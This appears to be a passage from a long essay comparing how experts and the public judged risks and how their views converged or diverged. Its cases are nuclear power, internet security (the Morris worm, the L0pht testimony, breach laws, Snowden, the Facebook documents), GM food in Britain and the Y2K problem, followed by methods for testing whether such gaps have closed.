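Generational turnover is too slow to explain such quick changes. New adults replace only about 3% of a country's adults in two years. Even if all of them supported nuclear power and everyone who died had opposed it, support would rise by about 3 points, but in Sweden it rose by 23. Young Swedes, who have no memory of Chernobyl, are also less favourable than pensioners (41% against 50%). American adults under 35 are more willing than those over 55 to have a plant nearby, but slightly less likely to want more national emphasis on nuclear power.

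### Less afraid, or keener on the electricity?

The French barometer is the best test, because it measures perceived risk and support separately. Support for new plants rose by 6 points in the year to November 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine and energy prices soared. *Baromètre 2023* (Lutun and Bourgois, 2023) reports that 39% rated the risk from nuclear plants as high that November, in line with the previous four years. But the share who chose energy independence as the main argument for nuclear power rose by 7 points to 43%. Most of the rise in support therefore seems to have come from people valuing the benefit more.

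The French public has not become much less worried about nuclear accidents. The share who think running plants for longer will cause accidents rose from 37% in 2022 to 41% in 2024, and 93% would not rule out an accident on the scale of Fukushima in France. A careful engineer would not rule one out either, so the 93% is less alarming than it sounds.

In the United States, only 13% of those who favour more nuclear plants, or about 8% of all adults, gave safety as their main reason. This is weaker evidence, because someone who has stopped worrying about accidents may give the climate as their main reason instead. Safety was still the most common reason among opponents, at 44%.

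Fear did fall at some point, since the French figure of 39% was a historic low. Better-run plants and the years without another major accident may both have contributed, and less frightened people may have been easier to win over when energy became expensive. Institutions could therefore have made the recent rise in support easier, but the timing suggests that they did not start it.

The neighbour in the earlier example, who counted each death in a catastrophe as 20 deaths, rejected a plant that would prevent 10 deaths a year. If the plant would prevent 22, the neighbour's score would be 22 − 1 − 20 = +1, and the neighbour would accept it without fearing an accident any less. Such support lasts only as long as the benefit seems large. Gallup suggests that low petrol prices may have helped turn a majority of Americans against nuclear energy in 2016, five years after Fukushima and with no new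 accident to explain the change.

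## How hidden internet failures became public

Internet specialists had to convince people that a technology was less safe than it looked, while nuclear engineers have mostly tried to do the opposite. In the 2004 study of American home computers, most people felt safe although technicians found spyware on most of the machines. Much of what the specialists knew reached the public through a worm, a Senate hearing, a disclosure law and two large leaks.

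### Why the early network was open to abuse

The internet's designers thought about security. David Clark, an MIT scientist who worked on the early design, recalled that they knew about untrustworthy people but "thought we could exclude them" (quoted from a Washington Post series in the 2015 blog post *Internet of Crime?*). That hope was reasonable when most users were researchers, whose institutions could take away a troublemaker's account.

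Vint Cerf, who helped design the rules by which computers exchange data over the internet, has given other reasons. eWeek's *Why Vint Cerf Thinks Net Security Should Go Back to the Future* reports that the original plan had no firewalls around networks, and that Cerf saw a "sea change" when the general public, including some bad actors, came online. Cerf also left out encryption, which would have hidden messages from eavesdroppers. According to KnowBe4's *The internet's 'father' says it was born with two big flaws*, he had worked on the project for five years, wanted to find out whether the network would work at all, and thought engineers could add security later. KnowBe4, which sells security training, also says that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American eavesdropping agency, resisted encrypting the internet's basic protocols in 1978. If so, the agency's resistance was another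 reason for leaving out encryption.

These are memories from decades later, and a designer may prefer to describe an oversight as a trade-off. Metcalfe's 1973 warning shows that at least some engineers saw the danger at the time. Cerf was partly right that security could wait, since engineers later added encryption to most web traffic. Other repairs work well only if thousands of separate companies adopt them, and nobody can order all those companies to do so.

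### The worm and the first emergency team

On 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that spread from computer to computer without help from users. It got in through bugs in two common programs and by guessing passwords, starting with simple variations on the user's own name. Metcalfe had complained about passwords like these 15 years earlier. Morris apparently wanted the worm to spread quietly, but it infected the same machines again and again until they could do little except run copies of it.

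The worm reached up to 6,000 computers within hours, according to GAO's *Computer Security* (1989), a report by the US Congress's investigators. University experts removed it from most sites within two days. People lost time, but the worm did no permanent damage, though the investigators warned that a few changes to the program could have made it destructive. The worm did little direct harm but had high signal value, at least for anyone who understood how it worked.

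The investigators also found that the internet had no central body to deal with security problems. During the outbreak, specialists who had worked out how to stop the worm struggled to tell others, partly because some sites had disconnected from the network that would have carried the advice. Within weeks, the Defense Department's research agency paid Carnegie Mellon University to set up the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT), the first organisation of its kind. System administrators could report attacks to it at any hour, and it sent out warnings and repair instructions.

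CERT mainly helped specialists talk to each other. Few members of the public were online in 1988, and its advisories were too technical for most of those who joined later. It also generally waited to publish a flaw until the software's maker had a repair ready. This kept attackers from learning about the flaw too early, but it left users unaware of it and gave the maker little reason to hurry. In 2000 CERT said it would normally publish flaws after 45 days, with or without a repair.

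### Seven hackers at the Senate

The best-known public warning came on 19 May 1998, when seven members of L0pht, a Boston-area hacker group, testified to the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee. They used only nicknames, such as Mudge and Space Rogue. Decipher's *Thirty Minutes or Less* (2025) recounts that Mudge had already been explaining the technology to congressional aides.

Fred Thompson, chairman of the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee, asked whether the seven could make the internet unusable nationwide within 30 minutes. Mudge said yes, and that one of them could do it alone "with just a few packets", according to the hearing transcript, *S. Hrg. 105-609*.

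Duo's *Time and the L0pht March On* names the Border Gateway Protocol as one of the weaknesses L0pht had in mind. The internet consists of many separate networks, and each uses this protocol to announce to neighbouring networks which addresses it can deliver data to. The neighbours had no reliable way to check these announcements, so an attacker could send false ones to divert traffic or cut one large network off from another. Mudge thought it would take engineers a few days to work out what was happening.

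Nobody tested the claim on the real internet, so the 30-minute figure is an informed guess. But the weakness was real. In 2008, a Pakistani company tried to block YouTube inside Pakistan, its false announcement spread to other networks, and YouTube disappeared for much of the world for about two hours.

The L0pht hackers also explained why users knew so little about security flaws. Space Rogue said a carmaker had recently sent owners 8,500 recall letters after finding three faulty cars, but a software company would not contact its customers after three successful attacks. Another member said some makers gave a fix only to customers who complained and told no one else about the flaw. Mudge added that many companies fixed problems only after L0pht had published them. The government also withheld information. The Defense Department immediately classified the findings of an investigation into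 attacks on the network, although the information L0pht had contributed was largely public.

Peter Neumann, a computer scientist who testified before them, said an Air Force official had told him that the service had no computer security problem, because admitting to one would get the official into trouble. Government Executive's *Y2K focus overshadows big security issues* (1998) reported that Neumann also called the year 2000 date problem, which was getting most of the attention, "just the tip of the iceberg".

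L0pht's members could benefit from alarm, since they sometimes took consulting work and later joined a security company. But they had also released a program that let anyone check one of their claims. Experts had said that uncovering a Windows NT password would take thousands of years, but L0pht's program could do it in days or even hours.

The committee took the warning seriously. Thompson and Senator Joseph Lieberman introduced a bill on government computer security in November 1999, and Congress passed it in October 2000. The Senate Governmental Affairs Committee's *Senate Passes Thompson Legislation to Ensure Government Cyber-Security* (2000) credited the law to numerous hearings, reports and tests, so L0pht was only one influence. The law covered only federal agencies, and Congress did not act on L0pht's request to make software companies liable for insecure products.

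Progress after that was slow. The House Subcommittee on Government Efficiency (2002) heard that few agencies had adequate controls, although the new reporting rules had exposed how bad the problem was. In 2019 the National Security Archive's *When Hackers Went to the Hill* judged that many of the problems raised at the hackers' hearing remained, including manufacturers' reluctance to build security into their products.

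The routing weakness has lasted longest. In a 2024 plan to deal with it, the White House admitted that people had been raising such concerns for more than 25 years, according to ITPro's *White House outlines plans to finally secure the border gateway protocol*. The main repair lets the holder of a block of internet addresses sign a statement naming the network that may announce it, so that other networks can reject false announcements. *RPKI* (2024) reports that signed statements covered more than half of all routes by then, but that only about a quarter of networks enforced them. Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes, But Four Attack Classes Slip Right Past* (2026) reports that coverage had reached 67% by June 2026, but that several other kinds of routing attack still get through. The senators had better information in 1998, but the companies that had to do the work gained little from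 doing it first.

### Making companies tell the people affected

Until 2003, an American company that lost its customers' data could usually keep quiet about it. A California law that took effect that July required companies and state agencies to tell Californians promptly if someone had obtained personal information that could be used to steal their identity. The requirement depends on where the customer lives, so an Oregon shop must also notify its California customers.

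*Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) describes two ways these laws could reduce harm. People who receive a notice that their data was exposed can protect themselves, for example by asking credit agencies to stop anyone from opening new accounts in their name. Companies may also invest in security to avoid the cost and embarrassment of sending the notices.

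The first big demonstration came in 2005, when ChoicePoint, a company that sold personal data, told about 35,000 Californians that criminals had obtained their records. People elsewhere asked whether they were affected too, and the company then notified about 110,000 more across the country. Forty-five states had breach notification laws by the end of 2009, and all fifty had them by 2018.

It's hard to measure whether the laws work by counting breaches, because companies now have to report breaches they once hid, so the count may rise while security improves. Romanosky and colleagues therefore used complaints of identity theft to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. States passed their laws at different times, so the researchers could compare changes in identity theft between states that had just adopted a law and states that had not. In the published paper, they estimate that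 the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1%. Breaches caused at most about 35% of the identity thefts whose source was known. If that share applies to all identity theft, the laws prevented about 2% of it.

Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, used about twenty years of data to estimate the effect of each of the laws' provisions separately. He compared each state that adopted a provision with a weighted mix of states without it, whose combined rate of identity theft had closely matched that state's before adoption. The estimated effect is the difference between the two rates after adoption.

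| Provision | Change in reported identity theft |
|---|---|
| Tell the people affected | −5.6% |
| Tell a state regulator | −9.6% |
| Tell credit-reporting agencies | −7.7% |
| Meet a fixed deadline | −9.3% |
| Report the theft of encrypted data if the key was stolen too | −11.5% |
| Let victims sue | −3.4% |
| Send notices even when the company thinks the risk is low | +4.9% |

Regulators have more time and expertise than most customers, which may explain why notifying them seems to help more. That would also be a reason to report AI incidents to a regulator. The last row is odd, because notices can't directly cause identity theft. Perhaps people who receive many unimportant notices ignore the important ones, or perhaps more notices prompt more people to report thefts that would have happened anyway. Kesari considers the second explanation but finds little evidence for it. An earlier study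 by Sullivan and Maniff reached the opposite conclusion about deadlines, encryption and low-risk breaches, so this ranking isn't settled.

Greenwood and Vaaler, in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (2023), found no fall in the number or size of breaches after states passed their laws, and no long-term fall in misuse of the data. Newly visible breaches could hide a real fall in number or size, but they explain the finding on misuse less well.

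It is also unclear whether customers punish careless companies. In 2014 thieves stole 56 million card numbers from Home Depot, an American home improvement chain, and a journalist revealed the breach before the company did. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, compared 188 Home Depot shops within three miles of a branch of its main rival with 114 that were farther away. The first group should have lost more business if angry customers were switching, but the researchers found no such difference. The estimate for sales has a margin of error of roughly 18% either way, so it can't rule out a fairly large loss. The estimate for visits is more precise, at about 6% either way, and makes a mass boycott unlikely.

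### Too many notices

A breach notice doesn't protect people who ignore it. In *(How) Do people change their passwords after a breach?*, Bhagavatula, Bauer and Kapadia (2020) used data from volunteers who let researchers monitor their home computers. Sixty-three of the volunteers had accounts on websites that announced breaches. Twenty-one of them changed their passwords, only eight within three months. Most of the new passwords were no stronger than the old ones. The sample is small, and some of the people who did nothing may have stopped using their accounts. In surveys, though, far more people say they changed their passwords. *Anatomy of a High-Profile Data Breach* (2023) cites one in which 88% of breach victims said they had.

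Many people never look into a breach. In *What breach?* (2020), the same team found that only 16% of 303 volunteers had visited a web page about any of six major incidents, including breaches at Yahoo and the credit agency Equifax. Of 59 people who probably had Equifax credit reports, 15 had read about the Equifax breach. People with more technical knowledge were more likely to read about the incidents, so the news was less likely to reach those who needed it most. The data did not include television news or browsing on phones, and the researchers estimated that it covered a little over half of the participants' browsing.

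Breach notices have since become very common. In a survey of 1,040 Americans for the Identity Theft Resource Center's *2025 Annual Data Breach Report* (2026), 80% had received a notice in the past year, and almost 40% had received between three and five. Among those who did nothing in response, 48% blamed fatigue, 46% felt helpless and 36% suspected the notice was a scam, according to NetSec.News' *ITRC Reports Record Number of U.S. Data Breaches in 2025*.

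The notices have also become less informative. In 2020 almost every company explained how the attack had happened, but in the first half of 2026 only 24% did, according to the centre's *Malicious Insiders Surge as H1 2026 Data Compromises Set Pace* (2026). Companies sent about 471 million notices in those six months, more than one for every American. Notices can also arrive too late to be of much use in protecting a bank account. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *2025 Data Breach Report* (2026) found that the last notification came 20 months after the 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, a payments company that held the records of 192.7 million people.

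### What experts do differently

Users may also take the wrong precautions. Ion, Reeder and Consolvo, in *"...No one can hack my mind"* (2015), asked 231 security experts and 294 other internet users to name the three most important things they did to stay safe online. Experts most often named installing software updates (35%, compared with 2% of the others), while the others most often named antivirus software (42%, compared with 7% of experts). Experts were about three times as likely to use a password manager, a program that remembers a different password for every account. The other users put much more emphasis on changing passwords often.

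Many of the non-experts put effort into habits that experts considered less useful, so these results don't show that they were unconcerned. Some sensibly feared malicious software but mistakenly avoided updates because they thought an update might contain it.

The experts were volunteers and the non-experts came from a website that pays people for small online tasks, so neither group was a random sample. People who earn money online probably know more about computers than the average person, so the real gap may be wider. Busse, Schäfer and Smith repeated the study in 2019 with 75 mostly European experts and 288 non-experts. The non-experts' habits had not changed, and the gap was as large as before.

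Experts agree on a few habits, but they also ask much else of people. Redmiles and colleagues (2020), in *A Comprehensive Quality Evaluation of Security and Privacy Advice on the Web*, collected 374 separate pieces of advice and asked 41 professionals to judge them. The professionals thought 89% of the advice was effective, and between them they put 118 pieces among the five most important things for a user to do, so someone who wanted to follow expert advice would not know where to begin.

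### When ignoring advice makes sense

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, thinks users are often right to ignore such advice. In *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), he compared the time it takes to follow the advice with the time it saves. Suppose an attack hits 1% of users a year, and each victim spends 10 hours clearing up. Then:

time worth spending per day = (0.01 × 10 hours) ÷ 365 ≈ 1 second

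Advice that takes more than a second a day to follow wastes more of people's time than the attack does, even if it always works. Checking every web address for signs of fraud takes much longer than that. Herley argued that experts mistakenly count the worst harm an attack could do instead of the average harm, and treat users' time as if it had no value.

This is a good argument against much security advice, but it has limits. A hijacked computer can send spam or attack other people's machines, and its owner does not bear that harm. As with nuclear accidents, averages also hide rare disasters, such as losing all one's savings or family photographs. Whether advice is worth following also depends heavily on the effort it requires. Automatic updates take almost no time once switched on, so they can easily pass Herley's test.

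His argument suggests that, wherever possible, engineers should protect people without requiring them to do anything. Engineers did something like this on a very large scale after a leak in 2013, which changed their behaviour more than the public's.

### Snowden and mass surveillance

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists thousands of secret documents. They showed that the agency was collecting records of nearly all Americans' phone calls, including who called whom and for how long, and obtaining foreigners' messages from American internet companies. Journalists were still publishing stories based on the documents two years later. Schneier notes in *The History of Internet Insecurity* that one story described two secret memos from 2012 in which Justice Department lawyers let the NSA search internet cables on American soil, without a warrant, for signs of foreign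 hacking.

NSA officials, a secret court and members of the congressional intelligence committees had known about the collection of phone records for years. Senator Ron Wyden warned in 2011 that Americans would be stunned and angry when they learned how the government was interpreting its surveillance powers, but secrecy rules prevented him from saying what he meant. In March 2013 the director of national intelligence told Wyden at a public hearing that the NSA did not knowingly collect data on millions of Americans. USA Today had reported the phone database in 2006, but Snowden's leak was much harder to dismiss because it included the secret court order.

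Public opinion shifted gradually. In 2010, Pew Research Center found that 47% of Americans worried more that anti-terrorism policies did not go far enough, while 32% worried more that they went too far in restricting civil liberties. By July 2013 those figures had nearly reversed, to 35% and 47%. Snowden's leaks can't explain the whole change, since the two polls were nearly three years apart. Approval of the data collection itself fell from 50% that July to 40% by January 2014. People seem to have turned against it only after several more months of news stories and argument.

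A federal appeals court ruled in May 2015 that the phone-records programme was illegal, and Congress ended it the next month. The records now stay with the phone companies, and the government has to ask for specific ones. Congress kept the programme for collecting foreigners' messages, however, and renewed it in 2018 and 2024.

Engineers changed their behaviour more than the public did after Snowden's disclosures. Google sped up its encryption of the links between its data centres. In 2014 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets the internet's technical standards, declared mass surveillance an attack that new designs should resist. From 2015 a non-profit project gave websites free certificates for encryption. The share of web pages that Firefox users loaded over an encrypted connection rose from about 40% at the end of 2015 to about 80% by 2020. The disclosures contributed to this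 rise, as did browsers' new warnings that unencrypted sites were insecure. The encryption protected people who had never thought about surveillance. In a Pew survey in the winter of 2014–15, only about 30% of adults had taken any step to hide their information from the government.

### The Facebook documents

Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, copied thousands of pages of internal research and gave them to the Wall Street Journal, Congress and the financial regulator in 2021. The best-known slides were about Instagram, which Facebook owns. In one survey, 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. Other documents described a programme that exempted millions of prominent users from some of the company's rules.

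Facebook's researchers had been reporting results on teenagers since 2019, and some of those results had reached senior executives. In August 2021, weeks before the first story, the company declined to give two senators its research on the subject.

Haugen's documents proved that the company had kept evidence of a possible harm private, but not that Instagram caused the harm. The girls were describing their own feelings, and Facebook pointed out that the figure applied to those who already had problems with body image. It also said that for each of 11 other problems, such as loneliness, more of the teenagers who struggled with it said Instagram helped than said it hurt. Facebook's response is a fair answer to the strongest headlines, but outsiders could check it only because Haugen had leaked the slides.

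In July 2020, before the leak, Pew found that 64% of Americans already thought social media had a mostly negative effect on the country. The leak did not produce a lasting demand for new rules. Support for more regulation of large technology companies fell from 56% in April 2021, five months before the first story, to 44% a year later. Much of the fall came from Republicans, so party politics probably mattered more than the documents. The question also covered all large technology companies, so people could have become more worried about teenagers without changing their answer.

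Facebook paused its plans for a version of Instagram for children within two weeks of the first story, and in 2024 Instagram made teenagers' accounts private by default. More than 40 states sued the company in 2023 over harm to young users. The Senate passed a bill on children's online safety by 91 votes to 3 in 2024, but the House never voted on it. The European Union passed a law in 2022 that gives approved researchers access to data from large platforms. Its first draft came before the leak, but it addresses the problem Haugen exposed, because outsiders no longer have to rely entirely on what a company chooses to publish.

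### The pornography panic of 1995

Sometimes the public was more alarmed than insiders. In July 1995 *Time* magazine put a shocked child on its cover under the word "Cyberporn". The cover story relied on a study by Marty Rimm, an undergraduate at Carnegie Mellon, which found that 83.5% of the images on certain internet discussion groups were pornographic. Many people thought this figure described the whole internet, and Senator Charles Grassley cited the study in Congress.

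Donna Hoffman and Thomas Novak, who studied online commerce at Vanderbilt University, quickly found serious flaws in it. Most of Rimm's material came from private adult bulletin boards that customers paid to dial into, not from the internet. The 83.5% figure covered only a small set of groups devoted to images. Three weeks later, *Time* admitted that pornographic image files made up about 3% of messages on the discussion groups, and that the discussion groups accounted for 11.5% of internet traffic. Multiplying the two puts these files at about 0.3% of internet traffic, although messages and traffic are not quite the same measure.

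The fear that pornography was nearly everywhere online had little basis, though parents were right that a child could find it, and a low average would not comfort someone whose child had. The Senate had voted 84 to 16 for a ban on indecent material before the article appeared, so *Time* added to an existing alarm. The ban became law in 1996 as part of the Communications Decency Act, and the Supreme Court struck down its main provisions the next year because they restricted too much lawful speech between adults. When a senator asked Neumann in 1998 whether Congress should set security standards for software, he urged caution and cited the act as a law that "was not done properly the first time".

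## Judging whether a gap has closed

By 1982, the NIH had exempted most recombinant DNA experiments with the K-12 strain of E. coli from its guidelines, and nobody in Cambridge came to object when Biogen applied to expand. The dispute over the technique looked finished, but within twenty years Europeans were fighting over food made with it.

When the public goes quiet about a risk, people may have changed their minds, accepted a rule they still dislike, or started thinking about something else. To help tell these apart, researchers can repeat the same survey and check whether insiders or the public changed their views, whether behaviour and law changed, and whether the issue only dropped out of the news.

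### Repeating the survey

Pew Research Center's *Public and Scientists Express Strikingly Different Views about Science-Related Issues* (2015) is a good baseline for the gap over genetically modified (GM) food. In 2014, 88% of 3,748 AAAS scientists said GM food was safe to eat, compared with 37% of 2,002 American adults. This 51-point gap was wider than the 37-point gap over the cause of climate change. Both groups answered within about two months of each other, though the scientists answered online and the public by telephone.

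Comparing such a baseline with answers to a different question can easily mislead. Genetic Literacy Project's *Pew survey* (2016) reported a "sharp improvement" because 57% of Americans had called GM food unsafe in 2014, while 39% called it worse for health than other food in 2016. But someone who thinks all food is unsafe can truthfully answer that GM food is no worse than the rest. Such people may be common, since 69% of Americans in the 2014 survey said that food grown with pesticides was generally unsafe. Opinion may have improved, but these two figures can't show it. Gallup used a third wording and found that 54% of Americans did not think GM food posed a serious health hazard.

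A biased question can still measure change if pollsters repeat it exactly. *Weekend update*, from Kahan's Cultural Cognition Project, criticized Pew for asking about GM food straight after pesticides, an order that could make people more anxious. If Pew kept that order in its next survey, the bias would probably be similar in both surveys and would mostly cancel out of the difference.

A small change between two surveys is worth taking seriously only if it exceeds the margin of error on the difference. Pew Research Center found that public support for animal research fell from 52% in 2009 to 47% in 2014. The 2014 survey had a margin of error of 3.1 points. If the earlier one was equally precise, the margin on the difference is √(3.1² + 3.1²), or about 4.4 points, which the 5-point fall only just exceeds.

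### Who moved, and what they did

A gap can shrink because either group changes its view. If the 51-point gap over GM food fell to 20 points, it could be because 68% of the public now thought the food safe, or because only 57% of scientists still did. The gap would be the same size in both cases, but the second would be alarming news about the food's safety. Surveys should therefore report each group's percentage as well as the difference.

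Behaviour and law are a useful check on what people tell pollsters. *Why Rational Argument Fails* (Mallinson, 2018) reports that around 20 European countries and regions had opted out of growing GM crops by 2017. These opt-outs fit a European survey in which opponents outnumbered supporters by three to one. But laws can outlast the opinions behind them, or lapse by accident, as the Cambridge ordinance did.

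Changes in attention are the hardest thing to distinguish from persuasion. Gallup found that strong opposition to biotechnology in food production was more common among Britons who followed the subject very closely (51%) than among other Britons. If some of these close followers lose interest and drift towards "no opinion", a poll will show less opposition even though nothing has reassured them. Pollsters can ask how closely people follow an issue and look separately at those who still do. A new incident is a harder test of whether the gap has closed. In Cambridge, a few gallons of bacteria in a sink were enough to revive old fears. Swedish support for nuclear power held up better, falling only slightly when media coverage halved.

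### From the laboratory to the supermarket

GM tomato paste and cheese went on sale in Britain in the mid-1990s with little controversy. The Open University's *Achieving public dialogue* dates the start of public concern to the late 1990s, when soya beans arrived from the United States and Canada with GM and conventional beans mixed together. People worried about labelling, their health and the environment, and these worries largely caused a long moratorium on growing GM crops commercially.

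It is a little misleading to call this the same gap reopening, because people were judging a new use of the technique. Mallinson notes that Europeans accept genetic modification more readily in medicine, and opinion about the laboratory bacteria may never have changed back. The scientists at Falmouth had good evidence that K-12 bacteria would not cause an epidemic, but it had no bearing on whether pollen would spread from a field or who would profit from the seed. Asilomar's organisers had left commercial uses aside.

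On the narrower question of whether GM food is safe to eat, the evidence supports the scientists. A 2016 review by the US National Academies found no substantiated evidence that GM crops on the market were riskier to human health than conventional ones. But according to Pew Research Center's *Chapter 6* (2015), Americans tend to doubt that scientists clearly understand the health effects, and people with this doubt have little reason to move towards the view of the 88% of scientists who consider GM food safe.

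### Who took part in GM Nation?

In June and July 2003 the British government held a public debate called "GM Nation?" before deciding whether to allow commercial GM crops. McCarthy, a newspaper reporter, counted 675 public meetings. *Most Britons 'oppose GM crops'* (2003), on the campaign site GMWatch, reprints part of the official report. People returned 36,557 feedback forms. Of those who responded, 86% were unhappy with the idea of eating GM food and 54% never wanted GM crops grown in the country.

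The people who filled in the forms had chosen to take part. Just after the debate, the polling company MORI interviewed a representative sample of 1,363 people. Ipsos' *GM Food* reports that 36% of the sample opposed GM food, 13% supported it and 39% did neither. In both groups, most people said that too little was known about long-term health effects (93% of those who filled in forms and 85% of the sample). The groups differed most over benefits. Only 13% of those who filled in forms accepted that GM crops could help developing countries, compared with 56% of the sample.

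Weighting the forms by age and sex would not have fixed this, because the main problem was that people with strong views are more likely to fill one in. Women were only slightly over-represented, at 54% of respondents and 51% of the population, though people from south-west England were badly over-represented, at 22% and 8%. Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues (2005), in *Using surveys in public participation processes for risk decision-making*, compared the two sets of answers and concluded that the wider public was divided, with much ambivalence as well as outright opposition.

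The biotechnology industry went further and claimed that campaigners had orchestrated nearly 80% of the forms. The debate's chairman rejected this. His team had checked 200 forms and found only three that copied the same list of questions. That check would miss people who used their own words after campaigners had encouraged them. But volunteers with strong opinions would produce much the same result without any orchestration.

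The organisers also ran ten discussion groups for people with no previous involvement. Each group met twice, two weeks apart, and members read about the subject in between. They became more convinced of the medical benefits but also more worried about the risks, which counts against the expectation that information reassures people. They wanted to delay GM crops, whereas just over half of the open debate's respondents wanted to ban them permanently.

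MORI's series shows why the second and fourth tests matter. Opposition to GM food fell from 56% in February 2003 to 36% after the debate, which could be mistaken for rapid convergence, but the opponents had moved to "neither" and "don't know", and support slipped from 14% to 13%. The share who were very interested in the issue had also fallen, from 22% in 2002 to 15%. A year later, GMWatch's *Public opposition to GM crops has hardened during the past two years* (2004) reprinted news of a *Which?* magazine poll that found concern rising again. In 2004 the government approved one variety of GM maize and banned two other crops, but the large biotechnology companies gave up hope of growing GM crops in Europe for the time being.

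### The year 2000 problem

Early programmers saved expensive computer storage by writing years with two digits. In 2000, a program that subtracted 97 from 00 to find the age of an account opened in 1997 would get −97 years. In the 1990s specialists warned that power stations, banks and aircraft systems might all go wrong at midnight on 31 December 1999.

*Y2K Aftermath* (Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, 2000) puts American spending on the problem at about $100 billion. It reports hundreds of failures in the first two months of 2000, none of which caused serious disruption. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) lists more failures from around the world. Fifteen nuclear reactors shut down, and a customer in New York State was billed $91,250 for renting a video for 100 years. In the worst case, British hospital software miscalculated women's ages, and more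 than 150 pregnant women received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome.

Many people concluded that specialists had exaggerated the Y2K risk because there were few serious computer failures when the year 2000 began. This was weak evidence, since we should expect few failures both if the danger was imaginary and if the repairs worked. The 1976 swine flu programme was easier to judge because most Americans were never vaccinated, and there was still no epidemic among them.

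The best evidence should therefore come from countries that did little. Quiggin (2004), in *The Y2K scare*, points to Italy, whose official committee first met in February 1999 and where only 20% of people thought the problem serious. Italy had no more trouble than Australia, which had spent an estimated A$12 billion. Small businesses that had ignored the problem also had little trouble. Quiggin concludes that most of the money was wasted, and that most organisations should have fixed things only when they broke.

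Thomas replies with figures showing that Italy did spend money, about $97 per telephone line in 1999 compared with $195 in the United States. (Telephone lines are a rough substitute for the number of computers.) This weakens the claim that Italy did nothing, but the figures cover only one year. The United States had started earlier, and its $100 billion comes to about $580 per line, so the difference in total spending was probably much larger than two to one.

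Late starters could also copy the early ones. The American official in charge of the effort said in an interview published by the Co-Intelligence Institute that engineers spent about a year testing lifts before establishing that they were safe. After that, nobody else had to test them. The price of repairing a line of code fell from a dollar or two to a few cents. Quiggin answers that Australia could have waited too. That is fair for Australia, but not every country could have waited, because the late starters relied on work that others had already done.

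Direct tests of equipment are more informative than the comparison between countries. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that 83 used dates and about three of those would have gone wrong. The Senate committee heard early forecasts that 2–3% of embedded chips would fail, but later forecasts put the figure at 0.001%. So the danger was real in some systems, but the early forecasts of chip failures were thousands of times too high. Government Executive (1999) reported that by December 1999 the official international forecast was for only a moderate impact.

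The two main witnesses, Thomas and Quiggin, both had a position to defend. Thomas had led a consulting firm's work on the problem, and Quiggin had called the danger exaggerated before 2000. Quiggin observes in *Y2K* that 25 years later hardly anyone has changed their mind and there has been almost no serious evaluation. A few large organisations could have chosen some systems whose failure would do no harm, left them unrepaired, and published the results. But managers had little reason to try this, because they would be blamed if an unrepaired system failed and were unlikely to be blamed for overspending.

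### Did the channel cause the change?

Even when a gap has closed, the hearing or law that came before it may have had nothing to do with it. The researchers who studied breach notification laws got round this by comparing changes in states with and without a law, and the same subtraction works for other channels:

effect = (after − before, with the channel) − (after − before, without it)

Suppose the share of worried residents falls from 60% to 40% in a town that holds hearings, and from 58% to 45% in a town that doesn't. The effect of the hearings is −20 − (−13) = −7 points, so most of the fall would have happened anyway. This assumes that the two towns would otherwise have changed by the same amount, and that the channel in one place does not affect the other. The second assumption failed in Italy, which used American repairs, and it would fail here if residents of the second town watched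 the first town's hearings on television.

Checking the timing of a change in opinion is an easy way to rule out some explanations for it. In France, support for new reactors rose before trust in the authorities did, so growing trust could not have started the rise. In Britain, half of the 20-point fall in opposition to GM food had happened by late June 2003, when the debate had been running for only about three weeks.

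Researchers then have to look for rival causes that fit the timing equally well. The soya shipments are one explanation for British hostility to GM food. *The origins of the debate* suggests another, a series of government and corporate failures. The most important was the disaster over BSE, a fatal cattle disease that spread to people through beef. People who had believed official assurances about beef had good reason to distrust the next ones. The two causes are hard to separate in Britain, so it would help to study countries that imported the soya but had little BSE.

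### The cases side by side

| Case | Who worried more | Who moved first | Main channel | Result | Strength of evidence | Who was nearer the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1973–82 | Scientists, then the public | Scientists | Pause, expert meetings, revised rules | Settlement, perhaps convergence later | Moderate | Scientists, once they had calmed down |
| Cambridge laboratories, 1976–82 | Residents | Unclear | Citizens' board | Settlement | Strong for settlement, weak for less fear | Supporters of the research |
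| Nuclear accidents, 1979–86 | The public | The public, towards more worry | Accidents and news | Neither | Moderate | Neither: experts expected too few melts, many laypeople too many deaths |
| Korean reactors, 2017 | The public | Undecided participants | Deliberative poll | Settlement | Strong for the panel, weak for the country | Not yet known |
| Nuclear power since 2020 | The public | The public | Energy prices and politics, more than any channel | Closer on support, less so on fear | Strong for support, weak for its cause | Not yet known |
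| Internet security since 1973 | Specialists | Engineers, in what they built | Hearing, disclosure laws, leaks | Neither, though protection improved | Moderate | Specialists |
| GM food in Britain, 1996–2004 | The public | Some opponents, towards "neither" | Public debate | Neither | Strong for the gap, weak for the change | Scientists on eating it; the environment is less settled |
| Year 2000 problem | Specialists | Officials and managers | Warnings, audits, hearings | Agreement to act, then dispute | Weak | Disputed |

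Whether a dispute was settled is much better documented than whether views converged, because a vote or a law leaves a record. In these cases, no one seems to have asked insiders and the public the same question about risk both before and after the channel was used.

### When the wrong side moves

The last column matters more than the one headed "Result". Suppose that in 1975 the neighbours of a nuclear plant had put the chance of a core melt at one in 2,000 reactor-years, while the experts said one in 20,000. (The neighbours' figure is invented.) Up to 2011, major accidents happened about once in 4,800 reactor-years worldwide, so the neighbours' estimate would have been 2.4 times too high and the experts' about four times too low. An information campaign that persuaded the neighbours to accept the experts' figure would have closed the gap but made the neighbours' estimate less accurate.

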